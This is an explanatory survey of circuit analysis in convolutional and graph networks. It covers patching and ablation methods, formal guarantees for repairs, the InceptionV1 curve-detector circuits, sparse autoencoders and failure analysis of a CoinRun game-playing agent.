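# Circuit analysis of convolutional and graph networks: diagnosing failures, and what symbolic repairs can guarantee

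## Circuits, failures and repairs in convolutional and graph networks

Circuit analysis traces one behaviour of a trained neural network to the few internal components that produce it. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings, the weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. When a network labels a cat as a car, there is therefore no line of code to inspect. Circuit analysis belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to recover readable algorithms from trained weights. If researchers can find the components behind an error, they may be able to change those components and leave the rest of the network alone. Some also write the change as logical rules, or as constraints for a program to solve, hoping to prove that it works.

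Most current circuit research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models. This section covers convolutional and graph networks. Convolutional networks process data laid out on a grid, such as images or the screen of a game. Graph networks process objects joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule or the junctions of a road map.

### How the two kinds of network compute

A convolutional layer takes in a stack of grids of numbers and puts out another stack. Each grid is a channel, and in a colour photograph the first three channels hold the red, green and blue values. A filter is one learned pattern detector, which the layer applies at every position of the image, and the grid of its results is that filter's output channel. Inside the filter sits one small grid of weights, called a kernel, for each input channel. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for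 feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write the operation as

A_out = Σ_in (w_out,in ∗ A_in) + b_out

where A_in is an input channel, w_out,in is the kernel that links it to the output channel, ∗ stands for sliding the kernel across the grid, and b_out is a constant called the bias.

Suppose a greyscale image has three rows and five columns, and every row reads 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, forming a bright vertical band on a dark background. A convolutional layer applies a two-by-two kernel with −1 and +1 in each row, and a bias of −1. At each position, the layer multiplies the four weights by the four pixels beneath them, then adds the products and the bias. Both rows of the output read −1, 1, −1, −3. The layer then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, so each row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0. This filter therefore responds where dark turns to bright, but not where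 bright turns to dark. Many networks then shrink the map by pooling. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each two-by-two block, which here gives 1, 0. This shows that the left half contains a dark-to-bright edge, but not exactly where it is. Later layers repeat the procedure on the channels of earlier ones, and the last layers turn the final channels into a score for each class.

A graph network stores a list of numbers, called a state, at each node. In one round of message passing, each node receives a message computed from each neighbour's state, combines the messages by a sum, an average or a maximum, and computes a new state from the result and its old state. Suppose node A has state 1 and its neighbours B and C have states 2 and 4. If the rule is to add half the sum of the neighbours' states to the node's own state, subtract 2 and apply a ReLU, A's new state is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2. With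 a maximum in place of the sum, it is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. A node's state depends on its neighbours after one round, and also on their neighbours after two.

A graph network applies the same weights at every node, much as a convolutional network applies the same filter at every position in an image. An image is a graph with a very regular structure. The main difference is that a convolutional filter has separate weights for a pixel's left and right neighbours, while an ordinary graph network treats a node's neighbours as an unordered set.

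### Circuits and the experiments that test them

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, made up of features and the weighted connections between them. They defined a feature as a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. In a convolutional layer the natural unit is the filter, and the connection between two filters in neighbouring layers is a kernel. Anyone who identifies a circuit is claiming that its components and connections carry out a specific behaviour, and that claim needs testing.

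The basic test is to interfere with a component and measure what happens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a set of components S on an input x as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x; S ← r))

Here f is the network, r is the set of values that replace the output of S, and M reduces the network's output to one number. For a cat photograph, M might be the score for "cat" minus the score for "car". If that margin is 3.0 in the intact network and 0.5 with one filter's output replaced, the filter's effect is 2.5.

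Ablation sets r to zero or to an average over many inputs, while activation patching sets it to the value the same component took on another input, such as a photograph of a car. The choice of r can change the result. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer patching, citing the argument that zeros and averages push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Yet on two tiny transformers whose algorithm they knew in advance, their method did poorly with patched values and recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros. Zeros may be less of a concern in a ReLU network, because a filter outputs zero wherever its pattern is absent. Setting one filter to zero therefore gives later layers inputs they could plausibly have received, but setting several hundred to zero at once to run a small circuit alone probably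 does not.

Patching every component in turn requires one run of the network per component. Attribution patching estimates the results instead. It multiplies the gradient of M with respect to a component's output (how fast M changes when that output changes slightly) by the difference between the output's original and replacement values. According to Barez and colleagues, the version that scores connections needs two forward runs and one backward run for the whole network. The drawback is that the estimate assumes M changes linearly with the output.

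Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is ablated or patched. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. The circuit is also necessary if removing it, while keeping the rest of the network, degrades the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that many researchers require both before they call a circuit faithful, and that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance. A fifth or more of the behaviour may therefore come from outside the circuit, and a rare error may fall within that part.

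### From InceptionV1 to transformers and back

Circuit analysis began with image models. *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, took nearly all its examples from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Olah and colleagues studied what made individual filters respond, then read the kernels connecting them as small images. One mid-level filter detects cars, and its kernels have positive weights for windows in the upper part of the field and wheels in the lower part. Other examples were dog-head detectors, which combine separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and curve detectors, which the same group later examined in much more depth. As a standard of evidence, they proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights change.

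This analysis was done slowly by hand, and two years later Hamblin and colleagues pointed out a gap in it. A diagram of the car filter with three kernels omits every other kernel that feeds the filter, so it doesn't show how well the simplified circuit reproduces the filter's real activity. It also doesn't show where the wheel and window filters come from. Hamblin and colleagues addressed this by pruning automatically. For a chosen filter, they scored every earlier kernel, kept the kernels with the highest scores and set the others to zero. They did no retraining afterwards, so that everything left in the circuit came from the original network. Their preferred score multiplies each value in a kernel's output by the gradient of the target filter with respect to that value, then averages the absolute values of the products, which is effectively attribution patching with zero as the replacement.

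The pruning experiments covered 60 filters in each of several ImageNet networks, including AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, and then all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet. Selecting kernels by gradient-based scores worked better than a baseline that kept the largest weights. Some filters' activity changed quickly as kernels were removed, while others kept similar activity after losing 99.9 per cent of them. For one filter in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of 12,864 kernels were enough to produce activity that correlated highly with the original over 2,000 images.

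Correlation ignores scale, and Hamblin and colleagues used its absolute value, which also ignores sign. A circuit whose output is inverted or twice too large would therefore still get a perfect score. They reason that one can trivially recover the original activity from the circuit's. A person can, but the network's later layers apply fixed weights and thresholds, and don't first rescale or invert the circuit's output to match the original.

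Meanwhile, most of the field had moved to language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, roughly words or pieces of words, and processes all positions in parallel. Attention heads move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform it within each position. Researchers found several circuits in small language models by hand, and in 2023 Conmy and colleagues described the workflow they had shared. Researchers first choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a metric. They then divide the network into units at some level of detail and patch the connections one at a time to find which ones the behaviour needs.

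The ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) algorithm automates the last step of circuit discovery. It works backwards from the output. At each unit, it replaces the value on one incoming connection at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt, then compares the resulting output probabilities with those of the full model. If the discrepancy grows by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection; otherwise it keeps it. One test used sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the language model GPT-2 Small tends to complete with two-digit numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had already found by hand.

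Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm tends to miss components that work against the behaviour, and that its results change with the threshold and the metric. They also note that the reference circuits they tested it against were identified by people and may contain mistakes. They tested the algorithm only on transformers.

Rajaram and colleagues then brought circuit discovery back to image models and showed that targeted edits could alter predictions and improve robustness, according to the summary in *EXP-CAM* (2025), a paper on explaining image classifiers. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska (2026) extended the search over connections to vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images, and criticised earlier vision methods for identifying important units without modelling the links between them. That criticism does not apply to the 2022 pruning method,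 in which each kernel is a link. Although later tools became standard, this automatic method for convolutional networks existed a year before ACDC, which corrects the common account that automation began with transformers and then spread. Barez and colleagues still describe large-scale circuit discovery in modern convolutional networks as limited, and their discussion of architectures beyond the transformer leaves out graph networks.

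### What changes outside the transformer

| | Transformer | Convolutional network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual unit in a circuit | attention head or MLP block | filter | part of a node's state, or of the message function |
| Where the same weights apply | every token position | every image position | every node and link |
| How results reach later layers | each layer adds to a shared stream | each layer computes new maps, then a ReLU | each round computes new states, often with a ReLU |
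| A natural comparison input | the same sentence with one word changed | the same image with the object removed | the same graph with a link or a length changed |

The third row causes most of the technical trouble. In a transformer every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, liken to a shared memory. The state at any layer is the input plus the sum of everything written so far. Conmy and colleagues can therefore draw a direct connection from an early head to a late one, across all the layers in between. In a plain convolutional network such as AlexNet, a filter in the second layer reaches the fifth only by way of the third and fourth, and there is a ReLU at each step. (ResNet18 and its relatives have shortcuts that add earlier maps to later ones, which brings them part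 of the way towards the transformer.)

Within a single layer, the kernels' contributions add up, as the layer's formula shows, but this no longer holds after the ReLU. Suppose a later filter computes ReLU(u + v − 1), where u and v are the outputs of two earlier filters and both equal 1. The result is 1, but setting either u or v to 0 reduces it to 0. Each therefore appears to account for the whole output, and their separate effects add up to twice the actual output. Reading weights by hand can also involve an approximation. For parts of InceptionV1 that apply two convolutions in a row, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together to get one readable kernel, which ignores the ReLU in between.

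Gradient estimates can also be wrong. Let M be ReLU(a − 1), where a filter's output a is 0 on the image under study and 3 on the comparison image. Activation patching raises M from 0 to 2, but attribution patching estimates an effect of zero because the function is flat at a = 0. In the other direction, from a = 3 to a = 0, M drops by 2 but the estimated drop is 3. The same errors occur in transformers, which also have nonlinear parts, but the residual stream between components is still a sum. Maximum operations cause a related problem, both in pooling and in graph networks that combine messages by a maximum. Only the largest value affects the output, so removing the second-largest has no effect, and removing the largest may have very little effect because the second-largest replaces it.

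However, ReLUs make proofs easier. Once we know which ReLUs output zero, the whole network reduces to additions and multiplications by constants, which mathematics has good tools for. Max pooling simplifies in the same way once we know which inputs are largest. The attention step in a transformer cannot be broken into such simple pieces.

Without token positions, a clean comparison is harder to set up. In a sentence, a researcher can swap one name and leave every other position aligned, so that a patched value differs in one known respect, but no fixed position in a photograph holds "the cat". Żukowska makes corrupted images with one program that outlines the object and another that paints over it with plausible background. The painted region may contain traces of the editing, in which case the patch also measures the network's response to those traces. Graphs are easier in one respect, because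 if two graphs have the same nodes, a researcher can patch the state of a single node after a given round of message passing. But when a changed link alters which nodes send messages to which, the two computations no longer match part for part.

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every location, which makes it easier to interpret but harder to repair. A reader has one kernel to understand where there might have been thousands, and the kernel's layout has spatial meaning, such as wheels below and windows above. Barez and colleagues suggest that this local structure may yield more modular circuits than transformers have. But an edit to the filter that fixes an error in one corner of one image also applies at every position of every image. Similarly, an edit to a graph network's message function applies to every link.

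Another problem is polysemantic filters, which respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues could find no visual trait that the three had in common. If a filter with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single kernel connecting them represents 25 relationships that no one can examine separately. Olah and colleagues also found that the network spreads the signal from a clean car detector across several filters in the next layer that mainly detect dogs. Transformers have the same problem, and researchers often train an auxiliary network to split their mixed signals into cleaner features. For convolutional filters, Hamblin and colleagues tried a method that needs less computation. They grouped the images that excite a polysemantic filter and pruned separately for each group, which in one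 case gave a subcircuit for terriers and another for metal. This shows how the filter comes to have each meaning, but it doesn't give someone editing the network a filter with only one meaning.

### Three questions about an error

Suppose an image classifier labels some photographs of cats as cars, and researchers have found a circuit for its "car" score that includes a filter like the one just described. This raises three separate questions, and people can easily mistake a favourable answer to one for an answer to all three.

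Researchers judge whether a circuit is faithful by running it alone and comparing its outputs with the full network's, usually averaged over many images. If most of those images show cars and the network handles them correctly, a circuit can score very well and still omit whatever causes the network's errors on the cat images.

Testing whether the circuit explains the error requires an experiment on images the network mislabels. For a mislabeled cat, one can replace the circuit's activations with those from a correctly labeled cat photograph and check whether the label changes to "cat", then repeat the test with a random set of equally many filters for comparison. The test needs more than one image because a single error may have an accidental cause. A failure mode is a recurring kind of error with a shared cause, and only an explanation that holds across many of its instances identifies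 that cause.

A repair is a change to a trained model meant to remove an error and leave the model's other behaviour intact. It can remove the error without any explanation of the cause. Lowering the bias on the "car" score until the network never outputs "car" would eliminate every one of these mistakes, but the network could no longer recognise cars. The accuracy that a repair loses on inputs the model previously handled correctly is called drawdown. A correct explanation does not ensure a successful repair either. Setting the responsible filter to zero may leave the wrong score high because a second filter responds similarly, or it may change the label but make other cats, whose faces the filter helped to detect, harder to recognise.

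One of the measures that Barez and colleagues propose for judging interpretability methods directly addresses this third question. It is the probability that a person fixes an error when given the explanation, minus the probability without it, so even a perfectly faithful circuit could score zero.

### What a proof can be about

All the evidence so far comes from measurements on chosen inputs. A formal guarantee is a proof that a property holds for every case in a stated set. It requires a specification, which is a precise statement of the required output for each input in a set, and a verifier, which is a program that tries to prove that a network meets the specification for every input in that set.

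The edge filter from the start of the section is small enough to verify by hand. At the position where it responded, the pixels under the kernel were 0 and 1 in both rows, and the result was 1. Suppose the specification is that the result stays above zero when no pixel changes by more than 0.1. All four weights have size 1, so the changes can shift the result by at most 0.4, and it never falls below 0.6. This proof covers infinitely many images, which testing could not do. If the permitted change is 0.3, the specification is false. Raising the dark pixels to 0.3 and lowering the bright ones to 0.7 gives a counterexample, with a result of −0.2. A verifier for a full network has the same task across millions of weights. Fast verifiers calculate ranges of possible values layer by layer, and these ranges tend to widen, so the verifier may finish with neither a proof nor a counterexample.

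The value of a proof for a repair depends on what the proof is about. When it is about a model, the specification constrains the outputs of the same network that people will use, for example by requiring that every image within a certain distance of a given photograph get the label "cat". A method that solves for new weights under such a constraint can produce the repaired model and the proof together. The guarantee covers only the stated set of inputs, so drawdown outside that set must still be measured.

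A guarantee about a circuit can cover how it was found or how closely it matches the full network. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides the first kind. According to Žukowska's summary, it certifies that the choice of circuit members stays the same under a limited number of edits to the example dataset. A circuit can be stable in this sense and still be unrelated to any error. For the second kind, a verifier can bound the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's over a whole region of inputs, rather than measuring faithfulness as an average. A proof about the circuit alone implies nothing about the network, but such a bound can let the result carry over. If every class score of the circuit provably lies within 0.2 of the network's score throughout a region, and the circuit's "cat" score provably exceeds its "car" score by more than 0.4 there, then the full network ranks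 "cat" above "car" on every image in that region.

Rule sets are the easiest of the three to reason about but the furthest from the network. Researchers can translate part of a network's behaviour into explicit if-then statements, an approach that Sawant and Krejčí connect with circuit work, and a logic program can then check those statements exhaustively. Rule fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer, is normally measured rather than proved. If it is 95 per cent on a test set, a proof about the rules does not constrain the network's answers on the other 5 per cent, and nobody knows in advance on which new inputs the two will disagree. Barez and colleagues raise the same difficulty about every simplified stand-in for a network, because two systems can agree on their outputs and still compute them in different ways. A proof about the rules applies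 to the network only if someone also proves that the two agree on the inputs in question, or builds the rules into the running system so that they determine its answer.

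## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: a circuit read by hand and rebuilt

InceptionV1 contains ten filters that respond to curved lines, each to curves facing a different way. Researchers at OpenAI expected to understand them in a week but spent months. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested what the filters respond to. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traced how earlier filters produce that response, then used this account to build a replacement by hand. Rebuilding is a harder test than reading the weights, because a misreading can still sound plausible, but a network built from it probably won't detect curves.

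The ten filters sit in a fairly early layer called mixed3b and respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Olah and colleagues chose them because they fall between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs, and the curve filters emerged during that training.

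### From edges to a curve facing one way

Filters in the first layers respond to short edges at a particular angle. Later filters combine edges that lie end to end into lines, and edges whose angle changes gradually into small curves. By layer mixed3a, the network has line filters and a first set of curve filters, which are the main inputs to the ten curve detectors in the next layer, mixed3b. At each stage, the weights are positive along the shape that the new filter detects.

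A five-by-five kernel connects an early curve filter to a later one of the same orientation, and Olah and colleagues found that its strong positive weights form a curve. The kernel adds up the early filter's responses to the small pieces of arch along a larger one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the kernel has a weight of 1 at five positions, three across the top row and one at each end of the row below, and 0 elsewhere, and that the bias is −4. An arch makes the early filter output 2 at all five positions, so the later filter computes 10 − 4 = 6. A straight line along the top row makes the early filter output only 1, and only three positions on the line carry a weight, so the later filter computes 3 − 4 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0.

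*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined four of the ten later curve filters, spaced 90 degrees apart and chosen for their clean weights. Each had positive weights from early curves in its own orientation and negative weights from early curves in the opposite one. The early filters also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, which *Curve Detectors* calls an echo. The ten later filters have no echoes, and the negative weights may explain why. Suppose an arch produces 3 in the early arch filter and an echo of 1 in the early bowl filter. With weights of +1 for the same orientation and −1 for the opposite one, the later arch filter gets 3 − 1 = 2. The later bowl filter gets 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0, so the echo is removed.

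The other members of the family repeat the same pattern at other angles. If T stands for turning by a fixed angle, the weights approximately satisfy

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

where a is an early filter and b a later one. The weight between two filters depends on the angle between them, and the layout of the kernel turns with them. Ten early filters feeding ten later ones would have 100 kernels, but under this symmetry a reader has to understand only ten, because the rest are rotated copies. The network learned this symmetry by itself. When Olah and colleagues trained a different network in which they forced half of the filters to come in 16 rotated copies, it also developed curve detectors, though its accuracy was terrible because nobody had tuned it.

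This account is incomplete, since Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights. A conference abstract, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, also disputes the general view of features as assemblies of simpler parts, such as a curve made from line segments, and its title emphasizes inhibition. The curve circuit fits that emphasis fairly well, since the filter uses negative weights to reject curves facing the wrong way.

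### Do the filters really detect curves?

If a filter is a curve detector, curves themselves should cause it to respond, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. It should respond to many kinds of curve and not to unrelated things. Together, the ten filters in the family should cover every orientation.

Feature visualisation can test whether curves themselves cause the curve filters to respond. It adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make one filter's output as large as possible. For the curve filters the result was always a curve, even when Cammarata and colleagues added a term that rewarded variety among the images. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the output, so the curve must contribute to the response rather than merely appear alongside whatever causes it. An unrelated trigger of similar strength would probably have shown up too, but a weaker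 one might not, since the method looks only for the strongest responses.

For ordinary images, the researchers concentrated on filter 379. Its output before the ReLU averages about −200, and it fires (outputs a value above zero) in 11 per cent of cases. The patches of photographs with the highest outputs contain curves in the expected orientation. Patches with weakly positive outputs contain curves that are too flat or slightly turned, those with outputs near zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, and those with the most negative outputs contain curves more than 45 degrees from the expected orientation.

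Many of the photographs that activated the filter most strongly showed clocks, so the filter might detect clocks. To check, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each output in mixed3a by the weight connecting it to the filter, which gives that output's contribution to the total. They then turned the contributions into a picture, which showed the curves in the photographs. They treat the filter's output before its ReLU as an exact weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. But in this part of InceptionV1, describing the connection with a single readable kernel leaves out a ReLU, so the contributions are probably approximate.

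Nick Cammarata also labelled over 800 patches by hand without seeing the filter's output. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve, and the labels separated cleanly by output. However, he had drawn equal numbers of patches from each band of output, and strong outputs are very rare. When the researchers weighted the bands by how often they occur, most of the patches labelled as curves fell where the filter fired weakly or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves.

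They preferred a different weighting, which multiplies the size of each output by its frequency. An output of 10 that occurs 10 per cent of the time counts as much as an output of 1,000 that occurs 0.1 per cent of the time. This makes some sense, because larger outputs have a larger effect on later layers. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the filter's activity.

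That leaves 45 per cent, which *Curve Detectors* attributes to labelling errors and noisy images. Two observations give this some support. After looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata started to see afterimages and could no longer judge faint curves, and the contribution pictures showed subtle curves in many patches that he had labelled as having none. But those pictures come from the network's own earlier curve filters, so a subtle curve in one could be either a real curve that a person missed or a false alarm in the previous layer. The 55 per cent figure is better read as a rough lower estimate than as proof that the filter has no other use.

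Drawn curves allow more control than photographs, so Cammarata and colleagues rendered arcs of varying orientation and curvature. The best ones raised the filter's response to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. They also drew angles made of two straight lines, to test whether any shape with the right orientation would do. The filter responded partially when either arm of the angle lined up with its curve, more strongly when both did, and more strongly still as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. The filter therefore responds to straight edges to some degree, which the researchers regard as a natural result of how the circuit works, since a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius.

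The last test rotated photographs that activate one filter. As that filter's output fell, the next filter's output rose, which shows that they detect rotated versions of the same feature. The claim that the family covers every orientation is less well supported, because its combined response has two large gaps on one side and smaller ones on the other. *Curve Detectors* suggests that another group of filters, each responding to curves in two orientations, helps to fill these gaps.

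### The hand-set weights

These tests all concern what the filters do. To check the account of how they do it, the researchers rebuilt the circuit from scratch. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of filters over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The program's author set the new network's parameters, around 50,000 of them, without looking at the learned values. The design used the elements described above: edges that combine into lines and small curves, positive weights along each new shape, and rotated copies at every stage.

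*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial and learned filters on drawn curves. The artificial filters' outputs approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations, but the artificial filters lack tolerance of colour and texture, for which InceptionV1 has extra circuitry. For example, a filter for horizontal lines receives positive weights from filters that detect a change of colour across a horizontal boundary, whatever the colours, and negative weights from those that detect a change across a vertical one. A version with only the basic shape rules would do worse on a red curve against a green background of equal brightness.

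The comparison measures the filters' output, not the accuracy of a classifier that uses them. To measure accuracy, one has to replace the learned filters in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones, run the network on labelled photographs, and compare the result with both the intact network and one whose curve filters output zero. For instance, if accuracy were 70 per cent intact, 60 per cent without the curve filters and 66 per cent with the artificial ones, the replacement would have recovered six of the ten lost points. Agreement on drawn curves isn't enough to predict the real numbers. Later filters for circles and spirals apply fixed weights to the curve filters' outputs, so they could fail if the artificial outputs were on a different scale. Photographs are also full of colours and textures, which the artificial version handles badly.

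Even so, the rebuilding is strong evidence. Because the 50,000 weights were derived from a few rules rather than copied from the trained network, the result shows that those rules are enough to detect curves. If the written account had left out an essential step, the artificial filters should have failed visibly. The rebuilding can't show by itself that InceptionV1 uses these rules and no others, because two different mechanisms can give similar outputs. Showing that still requires reading the learned weights directly, which leaves some small weights unexplained.

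The published comparison doesn't prove that the artificial and learned filters behave alike on all inputs. The tests cover 800 labelled patches, some rotated photographs and a grid of drawings that vary in a few respects, which together are a tiny fraction of the possible image patches. The filters can't be equivalent on every input, since they are known to differ on coloured and textured ones. A provable claim would have to be narrower, such as a bound on the difference between the two for every greyscale arc within a certain range of radii. The published tests support such a claim for the inputs they included, but they don't establish it for the arcs in between.

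Those spaces matter because the learned filters are fragile. In the drawings, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see moved the output by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues found the same problem in edge filters as early as the second layer, and expected that changes to individual pixels could have even worse effects.

### What the circuit shows about errors

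This fragility is the closest the curve work comes to explaining mistakes. Cammarata and colleagues suggest that one could extract the important parts of such a circuit and study how tiny changes to an image disrupt it, perhaps as a step towards protecting whole models. The idea is reasonable, but they had shown only a change in one filter's output. The model produces its label many layers later, and the filters in between may combine enough other evidence to offset that change.

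InceptionV1 also has separate filters for animals facing left and right, and Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This error fits the reading of the circuit. However, the researchers caused the failure themselves. Finding the cause of an existing failure is harder, because nobody knows in advance which filter to look at.

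The effort required is another limit. Olah estimated in 2020 that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. Errors such as confusing two breeds of dog probably depend on later layers, where coverage was much lower. Cammarata and colleagues argue that the basics of a family of neurons are usually visible at a glance, while a full investigation takes months. But a glance is likely to miss the rare secondary responses that could matter most for an error.

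### A car signal inside dog filters

The curve filters are also unusually clean. The car signal is a harder case because InceptionV1 spreads it over its dog filters. Olah and colleagues call this spreading superposition and presume that it lets a network fit more features into a limited number of filters.

Suppose three filters each detect one type of dog, outputting 3 for that type and 0 for the others, while a car makes all three output 2. A later car filter adds the three outputs and subtracts 4. For a car it gets 6 − 4 = 2, and for any single dog it gets 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 0. The network can therefore recover the car although no filter in the middle layer is specific to cars. But if two types of dog appear in the same patch, the sum is 6 and the car filter outputs 2, just as it would for a car.

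Repairing one error can also cause another. If the first dog filter causes mistakes among dogs and an engineer sets it to zero, the sum for a car drops to 4 and the car filter's output falls to 0. The network can then no longer detect cars, and the engineer could not have predicted this from the dog filter's strongest example images, which all show dogs.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing curves

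Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to undo this mixing. An autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reproduce its input. In a common form, it takes the list h of a layer's outputs at one position, computes a longer list of feature values f, and reconstructs h from them:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e),  ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from few features. In the dog example, a car gives the outputs (2, 2, 2). If every pattern has length 1, three separate dog features of value 2 would reproduce these outputs with a sum of 6, whereas one feature whose pattern covers all three filters equally would need a value of only about 3.5. The penalty therefore favours learning a separate car feature.

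*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied autoencoders, which had become popular for language models, to the early layers of the network where circuit analysis started. The autoencoders produced additional curve features that fill some of the orientation gaps left by the ten filters. They also split filter 376 in mixed3b into two features. At least some of the filters that earlier researchers couldn't interpret turned out to contribute.

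The ten filters in the 2020 account still detect curves, but they are only part of how the network represents them. The gaps in the family came partly from looking at one filter at a time. A full description of the circuit would have to include directions that run across several filters and the weights that build them, which the hand-set version doesn't cover. Gorton presents the findings as very early and unsystematic, so it is unclear how much of the rest of the layer would separate as neatly.

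The new features are easier to name than to edit when repairing the network. InceptionV1 has no single component for a feature spread over several filters, so removing the feature means either running the autoencoder alongside the network or changing the weights of all the filters involved. Running the autoencoder introduces its reconstruction error on every image, while changing the weights can disturb whatever else those filters detect.

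## A game-playing convolutional agent: predicting which failures an edit will cause

When researchers removed InceptionV1's detector for right-facing heads, the network made the mistake they expected from its circuit. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, ran a larger test of this kind on a network that plays a video game. They identified features the network uses, removed them one at a time, and counted each kind of failure before and after. A game suits this test because a lost episode usually has a visible cause, such as the object the agent ran into.

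In the game, CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps through a level, dodging enemies and stationary buzzsaws, to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates each level at random, so the network can't succeed by memorising a few routes. The network passes one small picture through five convolutional layers and three further layers. It outputs a policy, which is a probability for each of nine actions, and a value, which estimates future reward. Since the only reward is a fixed bonus for the coin, the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level, discounted slightly for each step needed to finish. The network has no memory of earlier frames, but two shaded squares in the corner of the picture show the agent's speed.

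### From 32 channels to a few named features

Hilton and colleagues worked mainly on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels, because they found it much harder to interpret features in the others. They first calculated how much each number in this layer contributes to the value, using a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA) dα

Here A is the layer's output, F is the function that the later layers compute from it, ∇F is the gradient of F, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The method scales the layer's output from zero to its actual size, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the output. The entries of this product add up to F(A) − F(0), the difference between F's actual value and its value with the whole layer set to zero.

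This avoids the error that can come from using a single gradient. For ReLU(a − 1), using only the gradient at a = 3 gives an estimated change of 3 between a = 0 and a = 3, but the actual change is 2. Along the path from 0 to 3, the gradient is 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the path's length of 3 gives the correct answer of 2. The researchers evaluated the gradient at ten points, which would give 2.1 in this example.

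They then reduced the channels to a few features with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). They computed attributions for a few thousand frames and arranged them in a table, with a row for each position in each frame and a column for each channel. NMF approximates each row as a sum of non-negative multiples of the same few patterns. For example, the rows (4, 0, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 0) need only two patterns, (4, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). Attributions can be negative, so they put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. Most of the patterns were each concentrated on a single channel, so NMF largely picked out the channels that mattered most to the value.

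Hilton and colleagues named each feature by looking at the patches of game frames that activated it most strongly. Feature visualisation, which had worked for the curve filters, produced only clouds of colour. One feature responded to buzzsaws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to either the agent or enemies moving right. They could then colour a frame to show where each feature raised or lowered the value. Coins usually raised it, and buzzsaws and enemies usually lowered it. The same calculation works for the probability of an action, though they concentrated on the value.

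The feature names are only approximate. The coin feature also responds to the speed display in the corner when the agent is moving right at full speed. Attributions sometimes have an unexpected sign, perhaps because objects tend to appear together. Suppose the value should rise by 2 per cent at the end of a level, where there is always both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 per cent for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both work equally well on the training levels, but the second gives the wall a negative attribution.

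### Lost episodes and imaginary objects

The trained agent failed around one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues went through a few failures frame by frame and could usually work out what had happened. They published three hand-picked examples:

- A moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid.
- The agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, but in this game "down" also makes it step off a box, and it landed on an enemy.
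- The platform on which the agent was about to land moved out of view, and the agent didn't move far enough to the right.

None of these failures came from a feature responding to one object as if it were another. When the buzzsaw was hidden, the buzzsaw feature had nothing to respond to, so no change to that feature would have prevented the collision. A network with memory of the previous frame might have avoided it. The researchers also note that the program draws actions at random from the policy, and that an unlucky draw often contributed to the failure.

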